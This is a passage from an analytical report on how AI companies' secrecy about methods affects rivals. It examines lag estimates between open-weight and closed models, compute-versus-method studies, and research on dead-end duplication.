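| Relational database | 1970 | 1970 | Oracle's product, 1979 | 9 years | None |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | Partial in 1988, full in 1990 | 14 to 16 years | All of it |
| Karmarkar's algorithm | April 1984 | 1984, with key programming details in 1989 | OB1, 1989 | About 5 years | About 5 years |
| Google's file system | By October 2003 | October 2003 | Nutch's version, late 2004 | Over 1 year | Unknown |
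| MapReduce | February 2003 | December 2004 | Nutch's version, early 2005 | About 2 years | 22 months |

The last column counts only the time before a method became public, and leaves out anything outsiders would have saved by also having the code. For Karmarkar's algorithm, 5 years is probably far too high, because the sparse-equation techniques were already public and researchers may have read drafts of the 1989 papers years before journals printed them.

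Of the things a firm can disclose, the fact that a method works seems to have mattered more than one might expect. Fiacco and McCormick's book had been in libraries for 16 years, but few people thought of using its methods to challenge simplex until Karmarkar reported that his own method was faster. Researchers connected his method to the book's within about 16 months. IBM's attack on ciphers stayed secret for so long partly because outsiders did not know there was anything to find. DES was public, and some researchers worked out several of its design rules from the S-boxes, but this did not lead them to the attack.

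An AI company could keep that kind of secret about a cheaper way to train models or a capability it uses only internally, but it could hardly do so with a capability it sells.

The method mattered most when a capable team already had the same problem. Cutting and Cafarella had run into the limits of their own system and could start work as soon as they read Google's paper, but they needed Yahoo's engineers to finish the work. Codd's paper took effect much more slowly because nobody yet knew how to build a fast relational database, and IBM, the company best placed to find out, had an older product to protect.

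We cannot work out a typical delay from these cases. The average would be eight years if we used the longer estimate for the cipher attack and treated Google's two systems as one case with a two-year delay. Without the cipher attack, it would fall to about five. The average also depends on what we count as the end of the delay. MapReduce took two years to reach outsiders if we count Nutch's early version, but five if we count Yahoo's use of it for search.

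The cases are also famous, which makes them unrepresentative in ways that bias the picture in different directions. We know about IBM's attack because academics eventually found it, and a secret that nobody has rediscovered would not be on the list. That makes secrecy look less effective than it is. But if a rival matched a firm's secret method within a few weeks, probably nobody wrote about it, and leaving out such cases makes secrecy look more effective. Google's papers are famous partly because Hadoop succeeded, while many published methods never had developers like Cutting and Cafarella to build them.

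## How far followers trail the leading models

The four computing cases provide only a few dates. AI provides many more, because researchers test most major models on the same problems and know their release dates, so they can work out how long followers take to catch up. Most of these researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose makers sell access but keep the weights. This separates followers from leaders imperfectly, because many closed models also trail the best and open weights do not always come with a published method.

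### How to compute a lag

When a follower releases a model, its lag on a given test is the time since a leader's model first scored at least as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule to scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach that score, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

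By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, so estimates that measure the lag only on release days make followers look closer than they usually are.

A small error in a score can also change the estimated lag a lot. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points less, it would only have matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old by then. Epoch's margin of error, 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than that.

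Leading models improve in jumps, which tends to make lags look short. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January and a new one scores 110 in July. An open model that scores 101 in August is barely better than January's model, but its lag is one month because July's model was the first closed model to score that high.

This may explain an oddity in Epoch's figures. Epoch reports that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. But it also found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

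Fitting a trend to each group of models avoids the problem of jumps. Mozilla did this for open and closed models, using METR's measurements of the length of task a model completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. It estimated that open models lagged by 4.4 months. The task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. The length doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months, so the lag would soon be shorter than 4.4 months if both trends continued.

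### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The increase could partly reflect changes to the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the data behind the earlier estimate and 147.3 in the data behind the later one, while GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gap between them shrank by more than half even though neither model had changed.

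*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended that trend and projected that the lag would reach zero on the date in his title. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the same date on which Dborin's first calculation put the lag at zero.

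The measured lag depends on the choice of tests, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. In a 2026 analysis, open models trailed by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. Several of the private benchmarks were not fully private, and OpenAI had access to one of them, which could have raised the scores of closed models. Testers also often access open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. But the private tests would have to be very misleading to account for the whole difference.

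Government testers usually find longer lags than the main index does. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. Its method, inspired by item response theory from educational testing, estimates each task's difficulty and each model's capability together, so researchers can compare models that took different tests.

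In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Chinese models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. These are the lags for the same two models on different measures:

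| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main public index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | At least 7 months | Nearly 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind the leading models, depending on who measured it and how. The measures differ by more than most of the changes over time that people argue about.

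CAISI's detailed results help explain the gap between measures. On a public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, compared with 97.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had said its model was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding.

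Training on test questions could produce this pattern, but so could easy tests. When every good model scores close to 100%, the test cannot show which is best. PortBench's tasks are also longer and more practical, so GLM-5.2 could be weaker at such work without Z.ai having trained it on the public questions.

### The lag in cybersecurity

AISI estimated from its cyber results that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned that this estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

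Later tests suggest that those jumps were hard to match. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model performed well below the newest leading models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

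Anthropic described the same model as closer to the leading models. Five months after the company announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities had arrived. They meant the ability to build a complete cyberattack without human help, which a model can have while still scoring lower overall. Anthropic also had a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 was, because it competes with Z.ai and was criticising Z.ai's weak safeguards.

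### o1 and R1 as a test

The best-known case of a follower catching up is DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 even though OpenAI had withheld nearly all the details of its method. If keeping a recipe secret protects a lead for long, DeepSeek should have struggled. The length of OpenAI's lead depends on when the clock starts:

| Starting point | Time until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 |
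|---|---|
| OpenAI's project exists (November 2023, by Buck's account) | About 14 months |
| OpenAI announces o1 and sells an early version (12 September 2024) | 130 days |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 (5 December 2024) | 46 days |

Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days because the early version of o1 had already reached R1's score on the index he used. But R1 also roughly matched the full o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, and customers had been able to use the full o1 for less than seven weeks when R1 came out.

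September is the most useful starting point for measuring the effect of withholding the recipe, because by then rivals knew the approach worked. DeepSeek would have needed some time even with OpenAI's recipe, so withholding it delayed DeepSeek by less than 130 days. November 2023 is a better starting point for measuring the effect of hiding the whole project, though OpenAI may not have had a model as good as o1 by then.

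DeepSeek was an unusually well-prepared follower. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It also had a strong model to start from, DeepSeek V3, which it released on 26 December 2024. A company without either would probably have taken longer to follow o1.

The method itself seems to have been valuable. V3 was 9.8 months behind the closed models on Artificial Analysis's main index. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released less than four weeks later, was about four months behind on the index Raschka used. The size of this improvement depends on the tests, however. V3 matched models from September 2024 on Epoch's scores, and those models were only about three months older than V3. Artificial Analysis scores old models on today's hard tests, which probably reward reasoning more.

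Other leading companies were no faster than DeepSeek, at least in public. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1 and more than five months after the early version of o1. It may have had the method earlier and chosen to wait.

DeepSeek then published its recipe, so other developers of open models no longer had to discover it. Yet the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models fell further behind closed ones after R1. Publication can still spread a capability widely without narrowing that gap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could read the paper too, and a method that everybody can use may improve leading models as much as it improves those of followers.

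### What a lag leaves out

Published estimates measure the lag from a leading model's release, or at best its announcement. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower matches it two months after release, the measured lag is two months but the real lag is five. Followers also hold models back, though usually for less time, since they have less to gain from keeping them private.

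Mythos Preview makes this problem harder. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that defend computer systems rather than to everyone. A count of publicly available models would therefore leave it out, although any measure of what Anthropic could do would have to include it.

A single lag figure also leaves out large differences between tasks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the model was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. At about the same time, AISI and CAISI judged it well below the newest models in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, on which the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open models were about seven months behind on that test.

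On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan through. The networks had no active defenders, so a lag on them is weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-protected company.

Measures of the gap also leave out price. AISI compared the cost of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at its maker's advertised price, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. For a customer with many fairly easy tasks, the trailing model may already be the better product.

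### Why a lag is not a diffusion delay

The diffusion delay is only the part of a follower's lag that publication would have saved. In the notation of the publishing rule, a lag measured from when the leader first had the capability is Ts, and the delay is Ts − Tp, where Tp is the lag if the method had been published. The estimates give some information about Ts but none about Tp, because nobody can observe the same follower catching up both with and without the published method.

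If a follower matches a leader after five months, and building the model would have taken it four months even with the full recipe, secrecy delayed it by one month. Another follower with the same lag might have needed only one month with the recipe, so secrecy delayed it by four. Raschka's chart would show the same lag for both.

Followers also differ in ways that have nothing to do with what leaders publish. On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's best model was 93 days behind the leading models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Both companies could read the same published research from the leaders, so publication alone cannot explain the 84-day difference. Amazon also has plenty of computers, since it runs one of the largest cloud computing businesses. Moonshot may have been more skilled, worked on the problem for longer, or learned more through distillation,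 as American security agencies allege.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives skill as the simplest explanation for Z.ai's success. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the first GLM model dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. A team with that much practice needs less help from other companies' papers, so it would trail the leaders only briefly whether or not they published.

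Computing power also differs greatly. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 7 × 10²⁵, more than ten times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and still scored slightly lower. Some of that lag would probably have remained even if OpenAI had published everything.

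A short lag does not prove that secrecy is harmless, either. If the leader had published its method, a follower that has now caught up might have pulled ahead, and the leader might then have had to move faster. The lag also describes only the quickest follower at each moment. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models, of which only 23 were the best open model when they came out. The other 301 lagged further behind, and their makers may have had much more to gain from a published method than Moonshot or DeepSeek did.

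## How much of a lead comes from unpublished methods

A company can lead because it puts more computing power into its models or because it has better methods, and a measured lag reflects both. Publishing gives away only the advantage in methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the two advantages in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025.

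### From test scores to computing power

For each model, the researchers recorded the developer, the release date, the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero. They calculated training compute with a standard approximation, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. For closed models they used outside estimates.

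They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of questions a model gets right to questions it gets wrong. It accounts for models gaining points more easily in the middle of the scale than near 100%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%.

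The period effect is the gain from being released later, given the same developer and compute. The developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", is how much better one company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The model effect is whatever remains.

They converted each effect to a compute multiple by dividing it by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result. For example, the period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 was 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the later period to get the same score.

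The same conversion gives these multiples for some of the developers:

| Developer | Developer effect | Compute multiple, relative to small developers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 61 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | No |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | No |

The estimates are least precise for the companies whose secrets people most want to know about. OpenAI's 95% range runs from about 0.2 to more than 500, even if we treat the 0.789 figure as exact. The rules for choosing developers imply that the data include three or fewer models each from OpenAI and Anthropic.

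Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, developers 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% came from differences between individual models.

### At the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues also looked at how the best score rose and how small a model could be and still pass a fixed score of 15%. The figures below are changes in log-odds and don't add up exactly because of rounding.

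| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | About 5,000 times more | About 50 times less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
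| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the entire rise in performance at the frontier. The researchers calculate that it explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and on that basis they claim that 80% to 90% of frontier performance comes from compute. The difference in developer contribution between OpenAI and Meta is 0.3, which has about the same effect as doubling the compute.

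Methods mattered far more for small models. Google's Flan-UL2 passed 15% in early 2023, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developer's own advantage contributed about equally to that reduction. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that proprietary methods mostly help companies put existing capabilities into cheaper models, and do little to keep their most capable models ahead.

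### What counts as secret sauce

A developer effect includes much more than unpublished methods. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters, then training what was left on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Nvidia published this method. The study's compute figure for Minitron is 94 billion tokens times about 4 billion parameters times six, so it covers only the last stage, not the training of the larger model. Some of Nvidia's apparent efficiency therefore comes from compute it had already used. Microsoft's best-known small models of the time, the Phi series, similarly learned in part from text that larger models had written.

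Good data, skilled engineers and practice with the test also raise a developer effect, and a company could have all of these without hiding any method.

In other ways the study understates the role of secrecy. It estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole period, so a secret that lasts six months barely changes the estimate. Once other companies learn the method, their models improve too, and the regression counts the gain as shared progress. The same happens when several companies each discover a method without publishing it, as at least three apparently did with the Chinchilla result. The 7.5-fold gain from shared progress may therefore include many former secrets, and these data don't show how long they lasted.

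Differences between models from the same company are also large. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Secrecy between companies can't explain most of that gap. Many of the models are adaptations of a shared base model, with 211 base models accounting for 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data. Where the researchers had no separate figure for an adaptation, they used the base model's, so a version tuned for exams and one tuned for chat can be listed with the same compute and have very different scores.

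### Doubts about the frontier result

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, four months before Llama 2 came out. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Compute therefore rose about 200-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compared with 5,000-fold from Llama 2, and the score also rose by much less.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷, is also an outside estimate. If OpenAI used a tenth as much and the rest of the equation stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and OpenAI's model would look much more efficient.

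The largest omission is reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use to answer questions. When they included them, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, although it was still the largest factor. The exclusion matters because o1's method is the best-known recent example of a valuable secret. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests, o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So GPT-4.5, the study's top model, was arguably not the best model when it came out.

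The estimate of shared progress also depends heavily on which models the researchers include. Fitting the equation only to major developers' models implies a gain of about 2.2-fold. Splitting those models in half by compute, with only 61 in each half, gives 1.7-fold for the lower-compute half and 51-fold for the higher-compute half. In the main sample, all of the gain came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, which would be strange if methods were improving steadily.

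Most of these results rest on one multiple-choice exam. Repeating the analysis with difficult mathematics problems gave broadly similar results. Compute explained 73% of performance at the frontier, shared progress gave an 11-fold gain, and the gap between a developer's more and less efficient models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold.

I trust the study's broad finding that compute contributed a great deal to leading models up to early 2025, but not its precise split of credit between compute and other factors. It offers little evidence on how much OpenAI or Anthropic gained from unpublished methods.

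### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a very different account in December 2026. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The equation Mertens and colleagues used starts from a 2020 paper on scaling that Kaplan helped write.

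Kaplan supported the claim with Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. 机器之心 reports that this loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5, so later training must have produced most of that gain.

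These figures show that the models improved, but not how much of the improvement came from methods. To work that out, an outsider would need each model's training compute, and Kaplan gave only an upper limit for most of them. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, wrote in a passage Willison quoted in March 2025 that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below 10²⁶. Anthropic could have increased its training compute several-fold since then without exceeding that limit.

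The word "most" also allows exceptions. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's new methods in 2026 were worth about as much as tripling compute. That gain is substantial, but a rival with three times the computing power could match it.

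Anthropic has an interest in the argument. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to help decide which models face safety rules, and Anthropic has wanted a lower threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to 机器之心. Kaplan was also arguing against a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits on pretraining loss. A company also looks good if it can achieve more with fewer resources. But Anthropic's preferred threshold would put more of its own models under the rules, so the claim does not only serve its interests. The company also acted as if its methods are valuable when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

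### Can both accounts be right?

Mertens and colleagues compared many companies up to March 2025, and their frontier result compares a Meta model with an OpenAI one, whereas Kaplan described one company and emphasized the following year and a half.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people had often overestimated the compute used to train its models, according to 机器之心. If the study's estimates were three times too high, Anthropic's compute multiple should be about 26 instead of 9. Overestimates like this make closed companies' results seem to depend more on compute, and less on methods, than they do.

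Some of the gains credited to compute may also come from know-how. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers must work hard just to keep chips busy as training runs grow. If a company keeps using the same share of its chips' top speed as its models get bigger, outsiders will see more compute but no progress in methods. A rival with the same chips but without the know-how might get much less out of them.

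Some methods are more useful at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Mertens and colleagues assumed that a method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, so their equation would count part of that gain as an effect of compute. They checked whether compute became more useful over time. The estimated value of extra compute was higher in the later periods, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the check was inconclusive.

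Compute also helps companies discover methods, because researchers have to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in methods as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling research compute with the same staff speeds up progress by about 37%. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So even when a company's latest model is mainly the result of better methods, the company's compute can be a large part of why it found them.

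Even if Kaplan is right about Anthropic, algorithmic progress includes methods that everyone knows. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using only public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the proportions may differ for leading models. But if data matter as much for those models, companies are withholding something important, since training data are among the things they disclose least.

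Some of Anthropic's gains may also come from methods that its rivals had first. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer observes that capabilities began improving about twice as fast at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but at Anthropic only in late 2025. The writer suggests that Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. DeepSeek published its recipe for this kind of training in January 2025, so if the suggestion is correct, secrecy explains little of the delay after that.

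### Inferring diffusion from catch-up time

Economists can also ask how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on international agreements to pause AI development, takes this approach. In the simplest version of its model, the follower's own research moves it forward at a constant speed, a, and diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month.

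Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G. The follower starts at speed a + δG, but it slows down as the gap shrinks because there is less left to learn from the leader. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, so u = δG/a. The follower then catches up after

ln(1 + u)/δ months.

The raw lead is the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its starting speed, G/(a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

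catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

Without diffusion, a leader that stops with a six-month lead stays ahead for six months. The more the follower relies on diffusion, the longer the leader stays ahead relative to its original lead.

Gan takes a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These assumptions determine u, the ratio of the follower's initial progress from diffusion to its initial progress from other sources, so diffusion's share is u/(1 + u). If diffusion ended when the leader stopped, the follower would take (1 + u) times the raw lead to catch up.

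| Raw lead | Catch-up time ÷ raw lead | u | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | About 67 months |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | About 30 months |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | About 19 months |

Gan states that the diffusion share is implied by the model and not directly measured. The share restates the ratio between two guesses. With a six-month lead, lowering the assumed catch-up time from 12 months to nine cuts diffusion's share from 80% to 58%, and lowering it to six months cuts the share to zero. Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81% for a six-month lead, but it uses the same two guesses.

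Diffusion here also covers everything the follower gets from the leader, including papers, former employees and distillation. A leader that publishes less would reduce δ, but nobody knows by how much. If secrecy halved δ, for illustration, catching up after the leader stopped would take roughly 14 to 19 months instead of 12, depending on the raw lead. If the leader kept moving at a steady speed, a follower that had been holding steady at six months behind would gradually fall to 12 months behind. In this model, secrecy matters more when the leader is still moving, because the follower depends on a continuing supply of new methods.

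Computing power has a large effect too. In Gan's fuller version, a follower that starts six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader.

Nobody has observed Gan's 12-month catch-up time, because no leading company has stopped. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. That delay is too short to test Gan's figure, and Anthropic's other research will continue in the meantime.

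## Whether secrecy slows the making of new capabilities

A firm that keeps a method secret can delay its rivals without changing how soon new methods are discovered. Suppose two companies are looking for the same training method, and the first to find it hides it. The second company gets the method later than it would have from a paper, but the date of its discovery is the same. Secrecy changes that date only if it changes the search, for example because firms repeat one another's failures or spend more on research when they expect to keep the results to themselves.

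Secrecy has opposing effects on the making of new capabilities. Studies of patent publication and wartime secrecy suggest that inventors do more follow-up work when they can read about earlier inventions. But a firm that has to publish at once may never start an expensive project.

### Repeated dead ends

Much research fails, and a firm that has learned what doesn't work has little reason to tell its competitors. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this problem, with drug research as the main example.

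Two firms start on the same risky line of research, which has a one-in-six chance of leading to a valuable drug and is otherwise a dead end. Either firm can move to a safe line, which pays less but is certain to work. The first firm to succeed on a line gets all of its value. Successes are public, but neither firm can see which line the other is working on or whether the other has hit a dead end.

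Suppose firm A discovers that the risky line is a dead end. If it told firm B, B would move to the safe line too and might finish first. So A switches without telling B, and B keeps working on the dead end. This happens even if the safe line is worth very little, because A still gains something by keeping B away from it.

Secrecy also makes firms give up on good ideas too soon. If B has heard nothing from A for a long time, A may have found a dead end and moved on, so B becomes more pessimistic. After t months of silence, B's estimate of the chance that the line is good is

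p ÷ (1 + (1 − p) × λ × t)

where p is the chance at the start and λ is the rate at which A gets results. In the drug example, p is one in six and λ is 0.065 a month for the stronger firm. The weaker firm's estimate therefore falls from about 17% to under 6% after 36 months, when it leaves for the safe line. If the firms shared their failures, silence would mean only that nobody had a result yet, and both would carry on.

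In Akcigit and Liu's calculation, which uses figures chosen to resemble the drug industry, secrecy raised the two firms' combined work on the risky line from 11 to 14.9 years per successful drug, and the cost per drug from $382 million to $499 million. The firms' combined value was 12% to 13% lower than under full sharing, almost entirely because of work on dead ends. This loss does not include the harm to patients from getting drugs later.

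Akcigit and Liu suggest paying firms to reveal dead ends, with the money coming from the firm's rival through a third party. If the safe line is worth $10 million after costs, payments of $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger one would recover about $22 million of lost value. They do not claim that the scheme is practical, because setting the payments requires details that nobody would have in a real industry. The scheme also assumes that a firm can prove it failed.

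AI research involves much trial and error, so companies probably waste effort repeating failures that their rivals didn't publish. But a failed AI experiment is harder to interpret than a finding that a drug is toxic. DeepSeek's early trials of reinforcement learning failed on small models, and a similar approach then worked on a much larger one. A rival that read only about the early trials might have abandoned a good method.

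The model also has just two firms, and their employees never change jobs or gossip, though AI researchers do both. On the other hand, AI companies also hide many of their successes, so their rivals can waste time repeating them.

### Outsiders who build on a result

The best evidence about whether openness leads to more AI research comes from Habibi, who found that language-model researchers' GitHub activity rose by 40% to 140% after Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023. He followed about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models and compared them with about 4,800 programmers who had worked on 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. Over 21 weeks around the release, he compared each person's weekly contributions, mostly changes to code, with that person's own average beforehand. He left out Meta's employees.

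The researchers' activity fell in the first week, perhaps because they were busy trying LLaMA. It then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, which could have caused some of the increase, so Habibi repeated the analysis using only the days before that release. The increase was smaller but still substantial.

The comparison group is the main weakness. Interest in language models was growing very quickly in the months after ChatGPT, so the activity of programmers on unrelated projects cannot show how much language-model research would have grown without LLaMA. A better test would compare researchers who used LLaMA with similar researchers who did not, but Habibi had no data on who used it.

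Only academics clearly contributed more to public projects. The estimate for industry researchers was also positive, but too imprecise to rule out no change. Their total contributions did rise, so some may have used an open model for work they kept private. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more new capabilities, since much of the work may have adapted LLaMA to tasks that closed models could already do.

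### Researchers who stop sharing problems

Companies' progress could also make researchers outside them more secretive. On 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the Fields Medallist Terence Tao (2026) wrote that good problems had become the scarce resource in mathematics. Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop. Tao feared that researchers would therefore stop sharing promising directions, which would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science".

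He also criticised AI companies for refusing to disclose their negative results. Without those results, mathematicians cannot tell which problems AI still cannot solve. This is the dead-end problem again, but here mathematicians, rather than the companies' competitors, lose time. A graduate student choosing a topic might find a list of the problems OpenAI's model failed to solve as useful as the proofs in its October release.

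Three days after his post, Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that AI companies' push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark was harming mathematics. In October, Tao said that OpenAI's release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects, according to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026).

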